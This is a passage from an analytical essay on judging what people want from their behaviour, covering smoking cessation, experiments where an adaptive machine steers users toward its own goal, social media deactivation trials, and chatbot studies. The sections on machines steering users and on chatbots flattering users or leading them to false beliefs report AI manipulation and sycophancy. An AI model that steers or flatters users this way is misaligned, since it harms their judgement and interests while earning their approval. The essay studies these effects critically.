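The low take-up is harder to interpret. All of these smokers had said they wanted to quit, but 89 per cent wouldn't stake any money on it. Some may not have meant it very seriously. Others may have had no money to spare, or thought they could manage without a penalty. And a smoker who has failed five times and expects to fail again would be right to refuse, because she would probably lose her savings and go on smoking. Turning down a commitment is therefore much weaker evidence of what a smoker wants than accepting one.

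### How many stop in the end

Few smokers quit in any one year, but they have many years in which to do it. By 2021, 66.5 per cent of American adults who had ever smoked had quit, according to the CDC, the national public health agency. Even if only 8.8 per cent of smokers quit each year, two-thirds would have stopped after 12 years, provided none went back.

In his 2009 book *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice*, the psychologist Gene Heyman relies heavily on this kind of evidence to argue that most people who become addicted eventually stop, usually without treatment, as work, family and other concerns give them reasons to. Doctors get a gloomier impression because the people they see in clinics are those who find stopping hardest. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties, but suspect that many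 of them were never strongly sensitised.

Selection complicates the figures on quitting. Health surveys commonly count anyone who has smoked 100 cigarettes, or five packs, as having smoked, so the quitters include people who were never addicted. Smokers who find it easy to quit also do so first. VanFrank and colleagues found that 15.3 per cent of smokers aged 18 to 24 had recently quit, compared with 5.6 per cent of those over 45. The rate at which young smokers quit may be a poor guide to the prospects of someone who has smoked for thirty years. The survey also left out people living in institutions, and some of those who had quit will start again.

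Deaths also inflate the figure, because smoking kills more of those who continue than of those who quit. If half of 100 smokers quit, and 10 of the quitters and 25 of the others have died by the age of 75, a survey would find 40 ex-smokers and 25 smokers. It would put the share who had quit at 62 per cent, when the true share was 50.

These corrections would lower the share who stop, perhaps by a lot among heavily addicted people. The share would still be far higher than a year of watching smokers would suggest.

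### Which stretch of a life to trust

A hypothetical woman starts smoking at 17 and smokes twenty cigarettes a day by 25, when she decides she wants to stop. She quits for a week or two at 28, 33 and 38, and for good at 45. In each of the first three attempts, her behaviour moves toward her aim in the first week and away from it over the next month. Her smoking hardly changes overall between 25 and 44, but between 25 and 50 it falls from twenty cigarettes a day to none.

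Even the longest record of her smoking is an unreliable guide to what she wanted at 30, although it agrees with what she said. Someone trying to help her at 30 can't see what she will do at 45. If she had died in an accident at 44, her record would have ended with two decades of steady smoking, though she would have wanted to quit just as much. What a person wants at 30 can't depend on how long she lives. Her quitting is also ambiguous evidence, because she might have stopped after a heart attack, or because cigarettes had become too expensive, without ever having minded smoking.

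Her three relapses by age 38 are also weaker evidence that she prefers smoking than they may seem. Going back to an option after trying the alternative is usually good evidence of preferring it, but she has only tried the first week or two of not smoking, when withdrawal is worst. According to Robinson and Berridge, withdrawal fades within days or weeks. The London commuters who tried another route only during the strike were in a similar position.

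People who have been off cigarettes for a year know more than current smokers about life both with and without them, so a smoker could learn something from whether they are glad they stopped. They aren't a perfect guide, since those who hated not smoking are more likely to have started again.

So at 30, whether her smoking is rising or falling over any period is poor evidence of what she wants. Her stated aim is better evidence, particularly if she has put effort or money into it, and her relapses mostly show how hard it is to quit. The same reasoning applies to smokers who don't want to stop. Among American smokers aged 65 or over, about 40 per cent didn't say they wanted to quit. A man of 70 who knows the risks, enjoys his pipe and has never tried to give it up may already be living as he wants, and we shouldn't infer that he secretly wants to quit because most smokers eventually do.

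## Machines that steer people as they adapt

Many machines now learn from their users while their users learn from them, which researchers call co-adaptation. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) tested how far a machine can use co-adaptation to determine the behavior people settle on.

They recruited people online, 20 for each of three experiments, and asked them to keep a bar on a screen as small as possible by moving a mouse or finger left and right. The size of the bar depended on the person's position, h, which ran from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. It also depended on a second number, m, which a machine chose and the person never saw. The machine had its own cost to reduce:

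Person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

Machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

The height of the bar was the square root of the person's cost. That cost is zero when h is 0.1 and m is 0.7, while the machine's is zero when both are 0. The two goals therefore conflict only partly, and neither player can reach their ideal alone. The screen and instructions were the same in every experiment, and only the machine's way of adapting differed.

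### Where the game can settle

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own action. For a fixed m, the person does best at h = m/3 − 2/15. For a fixed h, the machine does best by copying it, so m = h. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore h = m = −0.2.

Players can reach a Nash equilibrium without planning to, and it can be bad for all of them. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) had pairs of people play physical versions of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off if they both cooperated. The pairs mostly ended at the Nash equilibrium. People who played both sides themselves, one with each hand, cooperated.

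At a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses an action, anticipating how the other player will respond. If the person leads and the machine always copies them, then m = h and the person's cost becomes 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2.

In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a rule for responding instead of an action, like an employer who sets a commission rate and lets the staff decide how much to sell. Let the machine's rule be m = Lh. The person then does best at

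h = (22L − 10) ÷ (35L² − 50L + 75)

If L is 1, the machine is copying and the answer is 0.2, as before. If L is 5/11, the numerator is zero, so the person's best position is 0. The machine's action is then also 0, its ideal.

The table gives the costs at each of these points, and at one more that matters in the second experiment.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
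| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads (Stackelberg) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each predicts the other correctly | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine sets the rule (reverse Stackelberg) | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### A faster machine helps the person

In the first experiment, the machine moved toward the person's position 60 times a second, covering a fixed share of the gap each time. That share ranged from 0, where the machine stayed at −0.2, to 1, where it copied the person at once. Each person played 14 rounds of 40 seconds.

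When the machine stayed still, people settled close to the Nash point. When it copied them at once, they settled close to the point where the person leads, which cut their cost by 44 per cent and left the machine's unchanged.

The case of someone at −0.2 who tries moving to 0.2 shows why. If the machine copies them at once, their cost drops from 0.144 to 0.080. If it closes only 0.3 per cent of the gap at each update, their cost first jumps to 0.224 and takes almost four seconds to return to 0.144. The move lowers their cost only after that, so someone who judges it by what happens in the first second will go back. This is the same trap as in the game with buttons A and B, where the better button gave smaller rewards at first. A fast machine removes the trap by removing the delay.

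The same laboratory found the same shift when people moved in two dimensions. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 30 people tried to keep a circle small in 25-second rounds. They settled near the Nash point when the machine adapted slowly, near the other point when it adapted quickly, and about halfway between at a medium speed.

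Another 30 people saw a grid of dots around their cursor, shaded to show what their cost would be at each nearby position. The dots moved people back toward the Nash point. Isa and colleagues calculated the shading as if the machine would stay where it was, so it was accurate only until the machine responded to the person's move. Players of the button games were similarly misled when they could see what the other button would have paid.

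### A machine that predicts the person's response

In the second experiment, the machine followed the rule m = Lh and revised L after every two rounds. In one round of each pair, it added a small constant to its action. Comparing where the person settled in the two rounds gave an estimate of how far they moved for each unit the machine moved. The machine then switched to the L that would minimise its own cost if the person kept responding that way.

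The machine starts by copying the person, with L at 1. A person who responds ideally to this rule moves 0.2 left for every 1 the machine moves right. The machine's cost at that point falls when the person moves left, so the estimate favours a higher m, and L rises to about 1.17. But the new rule also changes how the person responds. They want m near 0.7, and each step they take to the right now moves m further that way, so they move right, to 0.24.

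If this continues, L levels off at about 1.35, where each side predicts the other correctly. The person's cost is then 0.060, a quarter lower than when the machine was copying them, and the machine's cost has more than doubled. People in the experiment ended slightly short of this point. The person benefited because the machine, though it accurately estimated how people responded, did not account for how they would respond to a new rule.

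### A machine that learns by trial

In the third experiment, the machine adjusted L without predicting anything. It used one value of L for 20 seconds and a slightly different one for another 20, compared its own cost in the two rounds, and changed L in whichever direction had lowered that cost. After ten comparisons, people who had started near 0.2 were near 0, the machine's ideal. Their own cost there is 0.096, 20 per cent more than at the start.

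The machine reached this result without inferring or modeling what people wanted. It needed only a record of its own cost function's values, whereas methods such as LOGEL infer a learner's goal from how the learner changes.

The evidence for this last step is weaker than it looks. Chasnov and colleagues report that people's final positions did not differ significantly from the machine's ideal, but the p-value was 0.07, close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. Their table of statistics also suggests a sample of nine people instead of 20. In a test of this kind, the t value equals the effect size times the square root of the number of people, and t is about three times the effect size throughout the results for this experiment.

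The result held when the machine started from a different rule, when the researchers moved the machine's ideal to other nearby points, and when they replaced both cost functions with differently shaped ones. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2025) have since published the work under the same title in *Scientific Reports*.

### Improving at every step and ending worse off

The equations show how people can lower their cost each time they adapt and still end up worse off. Suppose someone has settled at 0.2 while the machine copies them, at a cost of 0.0800. The machine tests an L of 1.1, which raises its own cost, so it cuts L to about 0.88. If the person stays at 0.2, their cost rises to 0.0868. They adapt by moving to 0.16, which lowers it to 0.0861, still above the original 0.0800, and the machine then cuts L again.

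Moving to 0.16 was the right response, and it lowered the person's cost, so it passes the test for a change that helps. But the machine's rule change had already taken away their previous outcome, which raised their cost by about ten times as much as their move then lowered it.

The machine's gain also depends on the person adapting. When the machine cut L, its cost rose slightly, from 0.0200 to 0.0203. The cost fell to 0.0130 only after the person had adapted.

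So the person could have done better by not adapting. If they had stayed at 0.2 whatever happened to the bar, the machine's cost would have been lowest with L at 1, and its trials would have kept L close to that. The person's cost would have stayed at about 0.080 instead of ending up at 0.096. To do this on purpose, they would have had to know that the machine was adjusting its rule, and accept a slightly taller bar in some rounds. Chasnov and colleagues acknowledge that people could counter the machine by reasoning at its level, but point out that the machine could then go a level higher, and so on indefinitely. They didn't observe this.

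People would have had trouble noticing that anything was wrong, because the bar grew by only about a tenth over 20 rounds of 20 seconds and they had nothing to compare it with. In a survey covering all three experiments and their versions with other cost functions, people typically rated their performance at −6, on a scale from −10 for perfect to 10 for failure. They were mostly right, in that they had found nearly the smallest bar the machine's rule allowed.

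People move steadily from 0.2 to 0, the position that best meets the machine's objective. Their own ideal is to be at 0.1 with the machine at 0.7. An observer relying on revealed adaptation would wrongly conclude that they wanted to be at 0, and couldn't tell from their movements where they wanted the machine to be.

Whether the machine harmed people depends on what we compare it with. They ended up worse off than with a machine that copied them, but their cost was a third lower than with one that stayed at −0.2 whatever they did. A company could accurately cite the second comparison to defend a product that steers its users.

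### From a bar on a screen to ordinary life

These experiments gave human adaptation close to the best possible conditions. The researchers assigned the goal, so nobody had to work out what was good for them. People controlled a single number, and the bar showed them at every moment how well they were doing. Late nights and cigarettes, by contrast, do most of their harm later, and people can't be relied on to reduce harm they can't yet see. That could leave them worse off than the players, but it could also make them harder to steer, because the machine's method depends on people responding consistently to its rule.

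In other respects, the setting favoured the machine. Each session lasted 10 to 14 minutes and paid 2 dollars, which gave people little time or reason to work out what was going on. They also couldn't switch the machine off. If they could have replaced it with one that copied them, it couldn't have kept their cost above 0.080 for long without them switching. That assumes they knew about the better alternative, and many of the London commuters apparently didn't know about theirs.

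It is also uncertain how well the results extend to more complicated choices. Isa and colleagues found the same effect of speed in a game where the person controls 64 numbers and the machine 128, but both players were simulated.

### Using the same mathematics to help

Some of the same researchers use game theory to design devices that respond to signals from the body. In *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, Gillam (2026) describes an experiment in which people tensed their forearms to make a cursor follow a moving target. Electrodes on the skin picked up the muscle signals, and a program called a decoder turned them into cursor movements. The decoder kept adjusting to each person while the person learned to use it.

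Here the person's and the decoder's goals largely overlap. In the model in Orange's *Co-adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans*, the person tries to hit the target with little effort, and the decoder adjusts to reduce error in hitting that target without making its settings too extreme. Fourteen people took part, with 64 electrodes each, and the decoder updated every 20 seconds.

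This time, people followed the target less accurately when the decoder adapted quickly, and they also changed their own muscle activity less. The two results probably differ because the machines were fast at different things. The machine that copied the mouse responded quickly but always by the same rule, which people could learn. A decoder that adapts quickly keeps changing the rule, so what a person learned a minute ago no longer works.

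*Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Merel, Pianto and colleagues, 2015) proved that, under the assumptions of its model, co-adaptation can't outperform the best possible fixed decoder used by someone who learns to use it as well as possible. But adapting the decoder can still help, because designers rarely know in advance which decoder is best for a given person, and the signals can change. In *Online Unsupervised Adaptation of Latent Representation for Myoelectric Control during User-Decoder Co-Adaptation* (2025), people moved cups with a muscle-controlled prosthetic hand. After the electrodes had shifted and the decoder had adapted, they took about as long as they had before the shift.

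Unlike the machine in the mouse game, a machine can also estimate what the person is trying to do. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot that helps people move their wrist and estimates their cost function as they move. For one representative participant, the estimate settled within about 20 seconds. The estimate makes the help more personal, but it describes how the person moves with the robot attached, and they might weigh effort and accuracy differently without the robot.

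A person may also want to be steered. Burden suggests that in rehabilitation, an interface could draw out muscle activity that is hard to ask for in words. *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the forearm experiment, reports a related result. Changing how heavily the decoder penalised its own effort changed how hard people worked their muscles, but not how well they followed the target. A therapist could use this setting to exercise a weak arm or rest a sore one, and the tracking score would look the same either way.

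## Social media and chatbots: growing use and its effect on users

Unlike people in the mouse game, who couldn't switch the machine off, social media users can close the app whenever they like. If they keep coming back and staying longer, the app may be good for them, or it may be habit-forming, as cigarettes are. To find out which is closer to the truth, economists have paid people to use social media less or to stop altogether.

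### Paying people to use their phones less

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded their screen time with an app. They studied the use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting. They tested a bonus and a time limit, assigning each at random, so some people got both.

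The bonus paid people 2.50 dollars for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes less a day, a drop of 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, they still used them 19 minutes less a day for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. The likely explanation is habit, meaning that the more people use the apps today, the more they want them tomorrow. Someone's use can therefore keep growing for a while even if the apps haven't got any better.

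Participants learned about the bonus three weeks before it began. Becker and Murphy's far-sighted smoker would have started cutting down at once, because a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. The participants hardly cut down in those weeks, and their response was only about 12 per cent of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take full account of their habits. Yet they understood the habit well enough to predict correctly, when asked, that they would still be using the apps less after the bonus ended.

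The time limit tested people's self-control. They could set a daily limit for each app, starting the next day. Like the Filipino smokers who staked money on quitting, people who set a limit presumably expect to overdo it otherwise. Of the people offered limits, 78 per cent set ones that restricted their use, and they kept using them until the final weeks. Access to the limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. A much smaller share of the smokers had signed up, but they had to risk money to do so.

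Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of the use they recorded, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes that the limits saved, because each minute avoided now also weakens the habit and so reduces later use. The estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade, and the volunteers weren't typical Americans. The researchers also helped people choose limits that matched their stated ideal, and simply offering the feature might have reduced use less.

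If the estimate is right, people would keep 69 per cent of their use even with perfect self-control. Someone who spends two hours a day on these apps might want to spend about an hour and twenty minutes. Much of their use could be good for them, but their total screen time doesn't show which part.

### How people feel when they stop

If social media made people much happier or much less happy, we would expect their happiness to change when they gave it up. In the largest experiment of this kind, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. They offered 150 dollars to a randomly chosen 27 per cent to stay off the platform for six weeks, and 25 dollars to the rest to stay off for only the first week.

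After the election, people reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Staying off Facebook improved their combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the many other outcomes they had tested. Both effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to the 52.4th. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average.

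Some groups may have benefited more. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 when they left Instagram, and people over 35 gained more than younger people from leaving Facebook. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the averages because the researchers hadn't planned them in advance.

Seven earlier trials, in which people stayed off social media for at least a week, found an average improvement of 0.11. PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* reports on an analysis that pooled past experiments and found no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction. On average, people seem to gain at most a little from staying off social media. But they don't seem to lose anything either, which is odd if using it makes them happier. In the 2025 study, Facebook users who were paid to stay away for only the first week, and who let the researchers track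 their phones, averaged about 51 minutes a day on the Facebook app.

The effects may be small because people replaced one app with another. Those who left Instagram spent as much time on their phones as before. Those who left Facebook spent 37 minutes less a day on it but only 9 minutes less on their phones overall. So the trial mostly compared each platform with other apps rather than with time offline.

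Surveys of young people seem more alarming. *Adolescent life satisfaction and social media use* (Twenge, Diomino and Rio, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 270,000 people aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries. The girls most satisfied with their lives were those who used social media for less than an hour a day. But this is a correlation, and unhappiness may lead girls to spend more time on their phones. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual correlational methods to their own data, the answers were wrong in unpredictable ways, and sometimes had the wrong sign. Their experiment included only adults, however, so it doesn't show how social media affects 15-year-old girls.

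### Using an app you wish nobody used

In these trials, people left while most of their friends stayed. A student who gives up Instagram on her own may stop hearing about parties, which wouldn't happen if everyone gave it up together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* that people can actively use a platform and still prefer that it not exist. They call this a product market trap.

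*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief, reports a test of the idea on more than 1,000 American college students, who knew that their answers could determine real payments. On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to give up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept using it, but they would have paid $24 for all the participants at their university, themselves included, to give it up together. Instagram users wanted $47 to give up the app alone and would have paid $6 for the whole group to give it up.

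For a student whose valuations match these averages, four weeks in which everyone on campus uses TikTok, including her, are worth $24 less than four weeks in which nobody does. If she alone gives it up, she loses another $55, for a total loss of $79. She is right to keep using TikTok while others do, but she would be better off if nobody had it.

The players in the mouse game were in a similar position, but on campus nobody needs to steer the student deliberately. Each friend who joins makes being left out a little worse, until she joins too. An observer would see use growing and each newcomer choosing sensibly, while students like her became worse off.

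By this measure, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would prefer that their campus didn't have the platform. When the researchers asked whether they would prefer to live in a world without it, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said yes. The two measures rank the platforms differently, so the exact shares are uncertain, but both suggest that many people use platforms they would rather not have around. Only 5 per cent of respondents would prefer a world without the Maps app, which is not a social platform.

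The 55 dollars may overstate how much people value their access. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, notes that people would pay far less to use social media than they would demand to stop, as we would expect from the endowment effect. The students were also young and heavy users, and Bursztyn and colleagues expect the size of the effect they found to differ in other groups. If older people feel even partly the same way as the students, trials that remove one person at a time will underestimate how much people would gain if a platform disappeared.

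### When longer sessions are worth less

A platform run only to make its users happy could still misjudge what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the potato chips and kindly refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

In their model, a user scrolls through a series of items, such as videos. While she is interested, each item is worth v to her, and costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead. After each item, there is a chance q that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, the items are worth nothing to her. But each one has a chance p of gripping her so that she goes straight on to the next without deciding to. On average,

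items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the items she wanted to see and the second covers the ones she saw because she couldn't stop. Let v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9. She then wants to see 10 items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its items more gripping.

| Chance that an item grips her (p) | Items viewed | Value to her |
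|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.9, her sessions almost double in length while their value to her falls by nine-tenths. Just above 0.9, a visit would leave her worse off, and because she foresees this, she stops visiting. A platform that tracked only her viewing would see steady success until she suddenly left, with nothing in its data to explain why.

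Sessions of 19 items could also be a good sign. If nothing kept her watching against her will, but the videos held her interest for longer (a q of about 0.947), she would also watch 19 items on average, and they would be worth 19 to her instead of 1. The platform can't tell from session length alone which of these it has achieved.

Gripping content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad. Suppose v rises by 0.04 whenever p rises by 0.1. At a p of 0.5, the user watches 11 items and gains 11, more than the 10 she gained when nothing gripped her. At 0.9, her gain drops to 4.6. Longer viewing therefore means she is better off, but only up to a point.

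Evidence from Twitter suggests a gap between what people engage with and what they say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compares a feed ranked by predicted engagement with one that shows the newest posts first. In Twitter's own tests, people had spent more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed. But that feed didn't match what users said they wanted to see, particularly on politics, and it amplified emotionally charged posts more than users' stated preferences would justify.

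Ranking posts by stated preferences might show people more of what they already believe. A user may sincerely prefer posts that agree with her and still be better informed if she sees others. Her stated preference is better evidence of what she wants to see than her scrolling is, but it doesn't settle what would be good for her.

Users could try to teach the platform what they want. Someone who wants calm music while working, but can't resist a favourite singer, could keep skipping the singer until the recommendations changed. She would give up some enjoyment now to get better recommendations later, a sacrifice the mouse players could also have made. In the model in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025), users who look far enough ahead succeed in steering the algorithm, while the rest end up with whatever keeps them engaged.

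### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

A chatbot can be gripping in a more personal way than a feed, by behaving like a friend. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how this affects people. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of a language model to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and seemingly eager for a relationship. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and told users about themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each, for a conversation of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

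In the first session, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more. Yet people who talked to warm versions were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. By the end, they were also more eager to seek AI companionship in the future. This looks like a mild case of the split between wanting and liking that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction.

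Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, and being sad to lose something can also be a sign that it was good. Many people also grow calmer about a close friend while becoming more attached. But friends usually come to understand each other better, whereas these people felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went by.

People's responses also differed a lot. Across all versions, 45 per cent of people came to both like and want the chatbot more, which may mean it was doing them good. Another 23 per cent came to want it more but like it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that this happens to one extra person for every 23 who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one.

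People felt better immediately after talking to a warm version of the chatbot than to a cold one, but this advantage shrank with repetition. After a month, the two groups didn't differ detectably in emotional or social health. The trial compared chatbots only with each other, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from chatbots in general. People who discussed politics with one for a month ended up in better emotional health than people who had a single conversation, although the researchers hadn't assigned people to these two groups at random. People who talked about personal matters for a month showed no such gain.

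Kirk and colleagues also cite other researchers' reports that chatbots can improve mood, reduce loneliness and ease suicidal thoughts. Their own model was not trained as a therapist, and people who turn to a chatbot because they are lonely may respond differently from a cross-section of the British public.

The trial is stronger evidence about how developers should interpret early reactions. Developers often train chatbots on ratings of single conversations, where the warm versions did best. A developer who relied on those ratings would overestimate how engaging people would find a warm chatbot after a month.

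### Ratings, flattery and regret

Ratings can mislead even about a single conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that might lead users to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that wasn't really theirs, or act against their own values. For example, a user might ask whether her boyfriend is "toxic" and then send him a message that the chatbot wrote. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic.

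Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. That is reassuring for the typical user, but so many people use chatbots that the total is still large. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of positive ratings than average. This was true in all subject areas, so it was not only because people rate personal conversations more generously.

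Ratings were much lower when people seemed to have acted on the chatbot's words against their own values, for instance by sending a message and then writing that "it wasn't me". This is partly a result of the method, because the tools used expressions of regret as one sign of such cases. But when people had apparently come to believe something false, ratings were above average. People can mark a conversation down for harming them only if they realise that it did, and someone who now believes his neighbours are spying on him may instead be grateful to the chatbot.

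These results are correlational, and the tools sometimes misclassified conversations. People also choose which conversations to rate. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that high ratings might reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide, which isn't always a mistake. A tired parent who asks a chatbot to plan the week's dinners, for example, may still be glad of it a year later.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives firmer evidence about flattery, from two randomised experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Flattering replies made people more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet people rated those replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. If they did use it more,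 they would be responding to the same flattery that had made their judgement worse.

### When people misjudge how much AI helps

People can also be wrong about whether AI helps with ordinary work, where the benefit is easier to measure. In early 2025, the research organisation METR ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, who completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. They took 19 per cent longer with it, but afterwards still believed that it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

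That result is now out of date, because the tools have improved enormously. METR began a second trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, though neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those may well have been the tasks where it helped most. Their reluctance alone would have been poor evidence that AI saved time, since developers in the first trial had wrongly believed that it was doing so.

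## Designing AI that follows changes in human behaviour

People can misjudge what helps them, as the developers in METR's study did, so a system that does whatever they ask will sometimes serve them badly. This is a serious reason to design systems that follow changes in people's behaviour instead of their requests.

### The trouble with asking

People's stated preferences go out of date. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and did so more often when the choice was hard. The researchers also trained models to predict each person's answers.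 For the least consistent people, the models usually made more mistakes as more time passed after training.

Working with a machine can also change what people want from it. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) imagine a developer who at first accepts a coding assistant's suggestions quickly, becomes cautious after some wrong ones, and relaxes again as the assistant proves reliable. The instructions she gave on the first day would soon no longer match what she wants.

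People also find some preferences hard to put into words. The walkers in knee exoskeletons couldn't describe the gait they had come to prefer. Even when people can describe their preferences, their answers depend on how the question is asked. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people like a medical treatment better when they hear its survival rate rather than its death rate, although the odds are the same. Their preferences also change depending on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

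Finally, people mispredict their own behaviour. Far fewer of the American high school smokers quit within five years than had expected to. People also don't always enjoy what they say they want, as the month-long chatbot experiment suggested.

Changes in behaviour avoid some of these problems. They are recent, don't have to be put into words, and respond to what happened instead of what the person expected to happen. If a man stops opening the news before bed, his phone can stop sending him headlines at that hour, and he doesn't have to work out why he prefers this.

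### An assistant that holds on to the past

The model by Tomašev and colleagues supports this case, because in it an assistant does harm by failing to keep up. In a simplified version with one person and one value, such as how much priority to give to job security, V is the person's current value, M is the assistant's estimate of it, and E is the value that would bring the most utility in current conditions. At each step,

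new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

new M = M + λ(V − M)

The person learns from experience at rate w, which pulls V toward E. The assistant updates its estimate at rate λ. It also influences the person, with strength α, and pulls them toward its estimate of what they used to value. (The full model adds random exploration and the influence of friends.)

Suppose E moves steadily by v per step, as it might if jobs were slowly becoming less secure. Once V and M are moving at the same pace, M must trail V by v/λ, because only a gap of that size makes the assistant update by v each time. The assistant then drags the person back by αv/λ per step. To keep up, the person's learning has to make up for this drag as well as the movement of E, so the person trails E by

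(v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

With the paper's standard settings (v = 0.002, w = 0.05, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1), a person lags by 0.04 without an assistant and by 0.08 with one. Raising α to 0.5 increases the lag with an assistant to 0.24.

The person may not notice. In the model, people use the assistant less when its estimate differs from their current values, but that difference is v/λ, or 0.02, no matter how strongly the assistant pulls. They therefore use it more than 99 per cent of the time in all these cases. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They prove that a stronger pull always makes the long-run result worse while E drifts steadily, and their simulations show that it also slows recovery from a sudden change.

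One remedy is to make the assistant learn faster. If λ is 1, the lag at the standard pull falls to 0.044, almost what it would be without an assistant. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that the assistant should pull less and learn faster whenever the person is far from E. But to do that it would have to know E, and then it would hardly need to infer anything from the person's behaviour.

### When learning pulls toward the wrong place

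All of this assumes that learning pulls people toward E. Tomašev and colleagues don't analyse what happens if it pulls them somewhere else, but a small extension of their equations, which is not in their paper, covers that case. Replace E in the person's learning term with a biased target, B:

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(B − V)

If nothing is drifting, M and V both end up at B for any positive learning rates, however strongly the assistant pulls. M stops changing only when it equals V, and the assistant's pull is then zero, so V stops changing only when it equals B.

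For the woman whose learning gave too little weight to tiredness, let V be the priority she gives to sleep. Suppose the optimum is 1.0 and her experience pulls her toward 0.6. She and her assistant both settle at 0.6, so the assistant matches her exactly, and in the model she uses it all the time. Both are still 0.4 from the optimum, and with the paper's standard settings she gets about 73 per cent of the utility she could have had.

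A faster assistant doesn't help here and can do harm. If she starts at 1.0 and has no assistant, she falls to 0.74 after 20 steps. With the standard assistant, she is still at 0.82 because it keeps pulling her back toward the better habits in its memory. The same pull that trapped people in the original model temporarily protects her here.

The assistant cannot discover the problem from V and M, since they agree perfectly. LOGEL would miss it too, because it would correctly infer that she was learning toward 0.6. The target might also depend on the assistant, as it did for the players whose machine moved them to its own ideal. So a designer needs either evidence about E from a source other than the direction of her behaviour, or a rule for acting without that evidence.

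### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

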